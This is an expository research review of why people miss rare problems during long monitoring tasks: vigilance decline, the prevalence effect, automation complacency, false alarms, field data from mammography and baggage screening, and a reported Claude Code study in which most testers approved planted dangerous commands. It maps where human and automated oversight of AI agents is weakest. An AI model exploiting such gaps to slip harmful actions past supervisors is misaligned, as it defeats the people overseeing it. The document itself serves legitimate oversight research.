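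Depleted resources, reluctance and lapses each explain some of the results. Broadbent wrote in 1971 that no single theory would cover everything known about long watches, and *The vigilance decrement* reaches the same conclusion after another half century of research. For tasks that involve reading and judging symbols, the evidence is weaker for depleted resources than for reluctance or lapses, both of which can occur in someone who is still fully able to do the job.

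### Which experiments resemble reading an action stream?

The tasks in these experiments vary widely, and so do the declines they produce. The digit-pair results come from a 2019 study by Victoria Claypoole and colleagues, as Gyles and colleagues report them.

| Task | Signal | Events per minute | Share of signals | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Pointer skips a step | 60 | About 1 in 150 | Accuracy fell about 10% after half an hour |
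| Image stream | Image stays slightly longer | About 72 | 1 in 10 | Detections fell within 3 minutes |
| Tones | Slightly louder tone | 15 or 30 | About 1 in 15 | Stricter criterion at both rates, lower sensitivity only at 30 |
| Digit pairs | Digits differ by no more than 1 | Varied | 1 in 50 or fewer | Hits fell about 35 percentage points between the first and second 6 minutes |
| Network numbers | Average is too high | 40 | 1 in 5 | Hits fell about 1 percentage point in 12 minutes |

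Mackworth's clock resembles agent supervision mainly because signals are rare, the watch is long and nothing happens if the observer does nothing. The judgement is very different, because every skipped step on the clock looks the same and is easy to recognise. The image and tone tasks are also poor matches, since they depend on small differences in duration or loudness. Fast events reduce sensitivity most in tasks like these, so their results probably exaggerate how much sensitivity a supervisor would lose.

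The network task is closer to monitoring an agent, because people have to judge symbols, the evidence is uncertain and some normal activity looks suspicious. But each set of numbers can be judged on its own, while the meaning of an agent's command can depend on a file listing from several steps earlier. Signals in the task are also far more common than harmful actions should be in a working product. The digit-pair task had much rarer signals and a much larger decline, so the one-point drop in the network task is not very reassuring, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

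The task of spotting words for four-legged animals may be the best match for the judgement involved in monitoring an agent. Participants had to read each word, understand it and decide whether it belonged to the category, and some non-target words were similar to the targets. An agent's stream also contains many harmless deletions. Thomson and colleagues found that participants' criterion became stricter during the task but their sensitivity did not decline. In a supervisor, this would mean letting more doubtful deletions through as the hours passed.

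A single coding agent acts about 4 to 12 times a minute, which is slow by the standards of these experiments. Attention usually declines less when events are less frequent. But laboratory events take only a glance to check, while an agent's average action comes with 240 words, so the supervisor has far less spare time than someone checking laboratory events at the same rate. The actions also arrive irregularly, with long pauses and sudden bursts, so the supervisor can't safely relax between them the way someone watching regular events can.

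Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over time when signals remain in view. An approval prompt stays on the screen, so the user can't miss the command by looking away for a moment. But the user can still miss a problem if the clue to it is in an earlier file listing that has scrolled off the screen.

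## Why do observers miss rare problems in systems that usually work?

People miss rare problems even when they have only just started watching and the problem stays in view. When there is usually nothing to find, they stop searching sooner or want more proof before they report anything. They also check a machine less once it has worked well for a while, especially if they have other work to do. An alarm can tell them where to look, but when harmful events are rare, most alarms are false and people may stop responding.

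### Missing what seldom appears

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

Research on long watches had already suggested that people miss signals more often when they are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments soon vanish, while a picture in a search experiment stays until the person answers. The prevalence effect occurs in search experiments too, so keeping an approval prompt on the screen until someone answers doesn't prevent it.

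Some of these misses happen because the observer presses the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people each search 1,400 pictures for tools. Half of them could press Escape during the next picture to reverse their last answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, before using the key | Missed, after using the key |
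|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to report tools they had just missed. Those without the key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had missed a tool. They had apparently got into the habit of answering "no tool" and pressed the button before they could stop themselves.

Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves seems too strong. Each group had only ten people, who saw 20 tools each in the rarest condition, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real rise in the miss rate from 4% to 10%. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the experiment with harder pictures that looked more like X-rayed luggage, and people with a correction key still missed many rare targets.

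Haste probably matters most in quick, easy searches. People in the 2007 experiment took less than three seconds per picture on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A user clicking through approval prompts may work as fast as the people in the experiment, but a key for correcting hasty answers could not have restored the ledgers.

### Professionals at work

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session.

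The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their practice had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images therefore contained enough evidence for an expert to find every cancer.

False alarms instead rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. With the formulas from the previous section, these rates give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the readers needed more evidence in the clinic before calling a patient back. The calculated sensitivity is lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79, but the clinic figures pool 14 readers with different habits, which can make sensitivity look lower than it is.

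The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the readers knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back for a needless biopsy, which may have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that if motivation mattered, it should have improved detection in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They couldn't have tested high prevalence in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

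An earlier study of radiologists by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Evans and colleagues explain that the study measured how well radiologists separated sick patients from healthy ones, regardless of how much evidence they needed to call a patient sick, so it could not detect a change in that threshold. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. Other researchers have found that US airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

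### Why rarity causes misses

Most of the evidence suggests that observers miss rare problems because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Being a professional made no measurable difference.

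The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when striking results are more likely to get published. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, where most real searches for danger take place.

People seem to find it hard to catch more by deciding to be more suspicious, though they should be able to if only the criterion changes. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, searchers have little voluntary control over the effect, and telling themselves that the search is important doesn't remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having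 them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

People also need some way of learning that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted their criterion more when they were told after every answer whether they were right. In some experiments without feedback, people who sorted items one at a time instead broadened a category as it became rarer, including items they had previously left out. By the same process, a supervisor whose agent had become safer might start objecting to actions that used to seem fine.

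Each time a supervisor allows an action and sees nothing bad happen, they have another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. This feedback is biased, because nobody tells them which approvals were mistakes and some mistakes look like successes, as the ledger deletion did.

Rarity can also make people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other. After one in four displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, which seemed to happen more often when the T was rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the T's rarity added little to most of their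 statistical models.

Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, since some of the differences between their models were small. The misses may also have influenced the reports of mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff's participants often knew when they had just made a mistake, and someone who suspects a mistake may be more willing to admit that their mind was elsewhere.

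A scrolling action stream may be even harder to monitor. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that people found 52% of targets in still displays and 40% in moving ones. They found only 37% of rare targets in moving displays, although movement lowered detection more than rarity did. In Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues' *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), 56 people watched the image stream described earlier, in which a few images stay on the screen slightly longer. They were better at telling these images from the others when the longer-lasting ones were more common. So when events keep arriving and disappearing, rarity may make people worse at recognising signals as well as more reluctant to report them.

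### Rare threats in email

All these searches use pictures or letters. The closest experiment to reading an action stream is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), in which people did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, some of them cyberattacks. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the participant, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.

Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so cutting the attack rate from 2% to 1% lowers accuracy about as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. If the curve held at the rates one would hope for in a working agent, perhaps one harmful action in a thousand, detection would be much worse than at 1%. But the data are too limited to extend the curve that far with confidence. The participants were 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky, and each student in the 1% condition saw only three attacks.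 If the students were split evenly among the conditions, the result for rare attacks comes from about 33 attack emails.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which better automated defences make the remaining attacks rarer and the person more likely to miss them. Better defences can still reduce the total number of misses. Suppose one agent takes a harmful action once in 100 actions and its supervisor misses 30% of them, while a safer agent does so once in 1,000 and its supervisor misses 60%. Over 10,000 actions, the first supervisor misses 30 harmful actions and the second misses six. But the second supervisor stops only four harmful actions, compared with 70 for the first. A company that had measured its supervisors on the first agent would badly overestimate how much they contribute to safety with the second.

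Each kind of harmful action is rarer than harmful actions as a whole. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied players of a mobile game who searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could account for part of the gap. Supervisors of AI agents likewise get less practice at recognising rare kinds of harmful action. Someone who has learned to look out for deleted files may let through a payment to the wrong account because they have never seen an agent make one.

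### Relying on a machine that works

In the search experiments, people had to find the target themselves, whereas someone supervising an agent is checking a machine that mostly gets things right by itself. Researchers call it complacency when people check such a machine too little because it seems dependable.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Participants in a simple flight simulation kept a moving target centred, managed the fuel and monitored engine gauges. An automated aid corrected most faults on the gauges, and participants had to correct the rest themselves. For one group, the aid corrected a constant share of faults, 14 of every 16 for some participants and nine of every 16 for the others. For a second group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

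People caught 82% of the faults that an automated aid failed to correct when the aid's reliability kept changing, but 33% when its reliability was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught faults very efficiently with either kind of aid. So they could recognise a failure, but they rarely checked the gauges when the aid behaved predictably and they had other work, as supervisors of coding agents usually do.

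Even the better aid in that experiment missed one fault in eight, far too many for an agent left to run by itself. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested an aid that failed only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to supervising a good agent. Most people noticed the failure when monitoring the gauges was their only task, but only about half did when they also had to steer and manage fuel. People with these extra tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Each person faced only one failure, so these figures are less precise than those from 1993.

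Automation bias, or trusting a machine's suggestions too readily, can make people perform worse than they would without the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 1999 with students in another simulated cockpit. Half had an aid that alerted them when something needed their attention, and half had only the gauges. When the aid gave no alert for an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, about 65% of responses followed the recommendation.

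A supervisor could make either error with an agent. They might overlook the `find` command because no warning appeared, or they might accept without looking at the folder the agent's explanation that it was removing old files.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that complacency follows from the way engineers divide work between people and machines. Engineers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens, as Mackworth's experiments had shown. And someone who rarely does the job by hand loses the skill needed to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

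Bainbridge also thought that people couldn't check a computer's decisions as it made them. If engineers gave a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information more quickly, a person can't repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. A supervisor who sees 240 words go by with every action is in roughly the same position, and judging by results would not have saved the ledgers.

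Bainbridge's argument about checking is strongest when the machine has all the information the person has. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where the computer has all the instrument readings. The user of an agent often has information the agent lacks, such as what the ledgers were for. The company's bookkeeper could have seen that the command was wrong without repeating the agent's reasoning. The argument still applies to work where the user has less relevant knowledge than the agent.

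### Is it wrong to check a reliable machine rarely?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. People who have several things to monitor must divide their attention, and they should give less of it to a reliable machine than to an unreliable one. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted researchers to first work out how often an ideal observer would look, and to call people complacent only if they looked less often than that.

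The objection is strong when applied to an agent. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, checking an action takes a minute, and a check always reveals the harm. Checking everything then takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for each harmful action found. If a typical mistake takes an hour to fix, checking every action would be foolish. But it could be worth the time if a mistake could destroy the only copy of a company's accounts.

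The 1993 experiment partly answers the objection. The constant and changing aids failed equally often on average, so an ideal observer would have had no obvious reason to watch the constant ones so much less. But the researchers recorded how many failures people detected, not how often they looked, so they couldn't compare anyone's checking with an ideal observer's. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and recorded which readings they checked before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked fewer readings than they needed to be sure the diagnosis was right. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more than those who had not.

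Someone who wants to check at the ideal rate also has to know how often the machine fails, and a good record is only limited evidence of this. If one action in 100 were harmful, a run of 300 harmless actions would still happen about 5% of the time. At roughly 40 actions per session, a user could go more than a week of daily sessions without trouble and still be unable to rule out a 1% failure rate. They could also have missed some failures.

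### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car using Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash includes a timeline from the car's records.

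| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The software keeps changing its classification and doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises the danger, but its design holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alert sounds and the car starts to slow down |
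| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The operator looked down towards a personal phone for about five seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. That left too little time for a surprised driver to brake, and the alert left barely enough time for a simple reaction. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

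The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for not dealing with automation complacency. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, so Uber had little idea how well its operators were watching.

One crash can't show how often people become complacent, and drivers look at their phones in ordinary cars too. Moray and Inagaki's defence doesn't excuse the operator, because watching the car was the operator's whole job, and at 44 miles per hour a car travels about 100 metres in five seconds.

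### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Uber's alert came too late, but a good alarm that came in time would spare people from watching everything. Suppose a program checks every action an agent takes and flags any that look harmful so a person can review them. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The program flags 80% of the harmful actions and only 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
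|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 flags are right, or about one in 26. The program wrongly flags only a small share of harmless actions, but they are 999 times as common as harmful ones. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common harmful actions are, even if the program stays equally good at telling them from harmless ones.

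| Harmful actions | True flags per 100,000 actions | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

A developer who tests such a program on examples where one action in ten is harmful will therefore think its flags are mostly right, even though most will be wrong when users turn it on in ordinary work.

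Making the program stricter reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the program still catches 80 of the 100 harmful actions, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08% for half its flags to be true. But if only the program's criterion changes and its sensitivity stays the same, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.08% also lowers the hit rate from 80% to about 40%. The program would then raise 80 false flags and about 40 true ones, and it would miss about 60 harmful actions instead of 20.

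Someone supervising one agent that acts every 10 seconds would see a flag about every eight minutes and a correct one about every three and a half hours. Most people would soon conclude that the flags mean very little. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people working on another task alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. A supervisor who did the same would look at about one flag in 26. If they chose those flags at random, they would find three of the 80 harmful actions.

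Ignoring the flags would usually be a mistake. If reviewing a flag takes a minute and always gives the right answer, a reviewer spends 26 minutes for each harmful action found, compared with 17 hours without the program. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile for any mistake that would take more than half an hour to repair. But 25 of every 26 flags are false, so a reviewer can dismiss many in a row and feel that the time was wasted.

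People sometimes keep responding to unreliable alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined records from US air traffic control centres in 2009 and found that nearly half of the warnings about aircraft getting too close were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore them. But about half of these warnings were correct, rather than one in 26, and controllers could check each one quickly on a radar screen they were already watching.

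Flagging makes harmful actions less rare for the reviewer. Nearly 4% of flagged actions are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all actions. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of the tools at 2% prevalence when they could not correct themselves. If a reviewer missed the same share, 25 of the 80 flagged harmful actions would still go through.

The 20 harmful actions that the program doesn't flag are harder to catch, because a supervisor who relies on the flags has little reason to look at anything else. At one minute per action, finding one by checking unflagged actions at random would take about 82 hours. Students in Skitka and colleagues' study missed far more events when they had an aid that usually alerted them, and a supervisor who gets used to waiting for a flag would probably miss more too.

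## Does the decline over time appear in real monitoring jobs?

In the monitoring jobs with the best data, detection declines much less over time than it does in laboratory experiments. Experts who read breast X-rays find nearly as many cancers at the end of a long session as at the start, and airport screeners get noticeably worse mainly when bags come quickly. But these workers have a good deal of control over their pace, know what they are looking for and often find out how well they did. People who supervise AI agents have fewer of these advantages, especially if they watch the agent instead of approving its actions.

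### The case against the laboratory

Robert Mackie set out the main objections to laboratory research in 1987, in *Vigilance Research—Are We Ready for Countermeasures?* Most experiments used people who had never done a monitoring job and had little practice. The signals, such as a pointer skipping a step, meant nothing to them, and nobody came to harm if they missed one. The results might be a poor guide to how trained people perform in a job they care about.

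Each of these differences could exaggerate the decline. Beginners are still learning how rare the signals are, while experienced workers adjusted to that years ago. People who see no point in a task have little reason to concentrate on it. Most participants can't slow down, look twice or pause, as many workers can. Peter Hancock goes further than Mackie and argues that the conditions psychologists use to measure the decline create it, according to *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016).

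European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces this limit to laboratory research on people keeping watch for long periods, not to studies of X-ray inspection. The paper's source for this is an airport security expert.

Still, the decline can't be purely a laboratory invention, because Mackworth began his experiments after trained radar operators had shown it during the war. A British report from 1944 found that operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after 45. But the report was brief, gave few details of its methods and didn't say how many operators took part, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They found 608 studies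 of the decline in a medical database but only four earlier ones from real workplaces. (They missed at least one, from an airport.)

### Breast screening

In England, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), usually in batches of about 35 women. If both experts tire as they work through a batch in the same order, they will both be tired when they examine the last women's mammograms. In the 2016 trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the second expert work through the batch backwards. They randomly assigned nearly 38,000 batches, covering 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres, to be examined by the two experts in either the same order or opposite orders.

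Changing the order did not meaningfully change how often experts found cancer, which was in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the trial was large enough for its results to make even that gain unlikely. The two experts also disagreed no more often when they read in opposite orders, as they should have if a fresh reader was catching cancers that a tired one had missed.

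A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could have missed a slower decline. But many experts read several batches in a row. In 2024, the team used the trial's data to follow 360 experts through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours of work for most of them. The experts called back 4.7% of women for more tests at the start and 3.2% by the 200th case. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

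Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the experts found just as many cancers throughout, but their data are also consistent with a modest decline. They estimated that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five extra cases, which compounds to about 8% fewer cancers found over 200 cases. The margin of error for that total runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. The radiologists found 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the tenth case in a session and 3.7 at the 150th, which would match a decline of 8%. The table also gives their sensitivity and criterion, calculated with the formulas from the section on long watches.

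| | 10th case | 150th case |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The radiologists remained just as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue but became more reluctant to report cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the same shift happened in England. English experts call back about five women for every cancer they find, so they are already acting on faint signs. When they become a little stricter, most of the women they no longer call back are healthy.

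### Baggage screening

Many airports measure detection by inserting pictures of weapons and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) used records of these tests to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues, detection in that study stayed steady when screeners inspected no more than 5.4 bags a minute. At faster rates, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled.

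Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. Both groups detected between 85% and 86% of the inserted items. During the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners handled bags unusually fast, which they did for about 15% of the images. Screeners also got faster as a session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. On average, those who answered a survey said it became hard to continue after about 40 minutes.

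The largest of these studies, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 inserted images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. Detection did fall slightly during ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes, and it fell faster for screeners with a heavier load. Working in a quiet room away from the queue raised detection by about one percentage point but didn't slow the decline. Screeners differed from one another much more than any of them changed during a session, so an airport would probably gain more from choosing and training screeners well than from shortening sessions.

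The effect of load is less certain than it looks, because Buser's and Latscha's teams both measured load as the number of bags a screener checked per minute. A screener who rushed, and missed things because of it, would count as having a heavy load even if the queue was short.

### Radar rooms, swimming pools and security cameras

There is less evidence from other jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found four workplace studies, one of which tested 16 radar operators by mixing simulated data into live air traffic data. Unlike the wartime operators, they didn't get worse at detection over time.

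Sharpe and Tyndall take the opposite view to Hancock in *Designing for human attention*, where they regard the decline as a biological limit that training and motivation can't remove. They cite research by Sharpe and others in which lifeguards' performance dropped within five minutes under complex conditions. They also cite a study in which security-camera operators got worse at detecting threats even though they were motivated and knew the job mattered. They give no detection rates for either group, so these declines are hard to compare with the ones in hospitals and airports.

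Sharpe and Tyndall are right that nobody can pay perfect attention, but people can miss signals at a steady rate without getting worse over time. In the English data, screening found cancer in 8,761 women. Another 2,046 developed symptoms and received a diagnosis within three years. Some of those cancers had probably grown since the screening, but experts must have missed others, both early and late in their sessions.

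None of the four earlier workplace studies covered security analysts, who watch company networks for intrusions. Their job is probably the closest to supervising an agent, since they also read computer-generated text and look for rare events that may resemble normal activity. The network experiment described earlier imitated this work, but its participants were only pretending to be analysts.

### Why field results are hard to read

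Experimenters know exactly how many signals a participant missed, but employers often don't. In Norway, Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had spotted it, so the hit rate leaves out cancers that both overlooked. The English team waited three years to see which women developed symptoms, which captures more of the misses but also includes some cancers that weren't yet present at screening.

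Airports can't wait for symptoms to reveal missed threats, so they measure detection with inserted images of threats. In Buser's study, these made up about one image in 45, far more than the share of real bags that contain a bomb, and the system immediately told screeners which ones they had caught. The frequent images and feedback may help keep screeners alert, which would reduce the decline being measured. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examines flaws and implausible combinations that can make the images look artificial, and reports that screeners typically detect 80% to 90% of them. In an undercover test that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention, screeners missed over 70% of the mock knives, guns and explosives, though the testers were presumably trying harder to fool them.

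Airport records also leave out false alarms. Buser's data show which bags screeners sent for a search but not whether the search found anything, and Latscha's team had no false-alarm data. It is therefore unclear from either study whether screeners had become worse at recognising weapons or only more reluctant to stop a bag.

Session length can also hide a decline. If screeners must stop after 20 minutes, their records can't show how they would have performed after an hour. If they can stop when they like, the tired ones may leave early, so that the data from later minutes come mostly from people who still feel fresh. The English team checked for a similar problem by comparing sessions of the same minimum length, and found the same pattern in all of them.

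The order of the cases can also create an apparent decline. In Norway, radiologists found 7.2 cancers per thousand readings among the first three cases of a session and 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann et al. suspect that coworkers sometimes told the radiologists about worrying images, who then read those first. They left the first three cases out of their main analysis, but some of this effect may remain. The English data are more convincing here, because two experts read the same batches in opposite orders and both called back fewer women as they went.

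### Which of these jobs resembles supervising an agent?

Detection seems to decline least when people set their own pace, look at each item for as long as they need, and choose when to rest, and to decline more when items arrive quickly. MITRE's *The Watching* adds that wartime radar operators' performance declined most when signals were brief, rare, faint and simple. The jobs differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each feature matters, but the jobs can still be compared with the two kinds of live supervision.

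| | Breast screening | Baggage screening | Wartime radar | Approving an agent's actions | Watching an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The reader | The screener, under pressure from the queue | The equipment | The user | The agent |
| How long a signal stays in view | As long as needed | Up to 20 seconds in Buser's study | Often briefly | Until the user answers | Often a few seconds |
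| What a signal looks like | Known signs of cancer | Known types of item | A small blip | Almost anything | Almost anything |
| Feedback on misses | Regular audits | Immediate, for inserted images | Probably rare | Rare | Rare |
| Measured decline | None or small | Small, larger at high load | Marked after 30 to 45 minutes | Unknown | Unknown |

A user who answers approval prompts sets their own pace, much like a mammogram reader. Over an hour or two, they will probably not become much worse at recognising a bad action, but they will probably get faster and more willing to say yes, as the mammogram readers did.

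Becoming less suspicious could lower an approver's hit rate more than it lowered the radiologists'. The Norwegian radiologists wrongly flagged about one healthy woman in 20 at the start of a session, and few users would refuse harmless actions that often. Suppose an approver can tell bad actions from good ones as well as the radiologists can recognise cancer (d′ = 2.83), but refuses only 0.8% of harmless actions. The approver's criterion is then about 1.0 and their hit rate is 66%. If the criterion shifts by 0.12, as the radiologists' did, the approver's hit rate falls by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the radiologists.

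Someone who watches an agent without approving its actions can't hold a command on the screen while they think about it, so their job is closer to the radar operator's or the lifeguard's. A coding agent acts about 4 to 12 times a minute, and Meuter and Lacherez found a decline when screeners saw more than 5.4 bags a minute. Screeners in Buser's study needed less than four seconds per bag on average, while a supervisor may need that long just to read a command and connect it with an earlier result.

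Some of Mackie's complaints about laboratory studies don't apply to supervising an agent. The text means something to the user, and the files at risk are often their own. This should help them stay interested, at least while the agent is doing something they care about.

But the professionals know much better what to look for. English mammogram readers must examine images from at least 5,000 women a year, which at normal rates would include about 40 cancers. They also take an annual test and audit their results against their colleagues'. A person supervising a good agent might see only a handful of harmful actions in a year, all different, and may never learn about the ones they missed.

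## How well do people catch errors when they supervise AI agents?

People miss a large share of the errors that AI agents show them. In the biggest experiment so far, testers refused about one in seven dangerous commands. In smaller experiments, where errors were much more common and people were often asked to look for them, people caught roughly 40% to 75%. Hardly any of these studies tested someone watching an agent live. Most can't show whether people missed an error because they clicked out of habit, didn't know enough or never saw the information they needed.

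### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

The biggest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

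Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to a separate model that judges each action before it runs, and this automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Readers can calculate how often the testers and the check agreed from the published figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
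| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They tended to miss the same commands as the check, so a user who reviewed only the commands it allowed would have caught very few more.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check performed equally well throughout.

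### How far to trust the tester study

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans would use the automated check by default instead of asking the user. The company had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly, and it hasn't published the list of commands. Still, the result is too extreme to be due to chance, which with 1,053 testers would usually move the figure by no more than about two percentage points.

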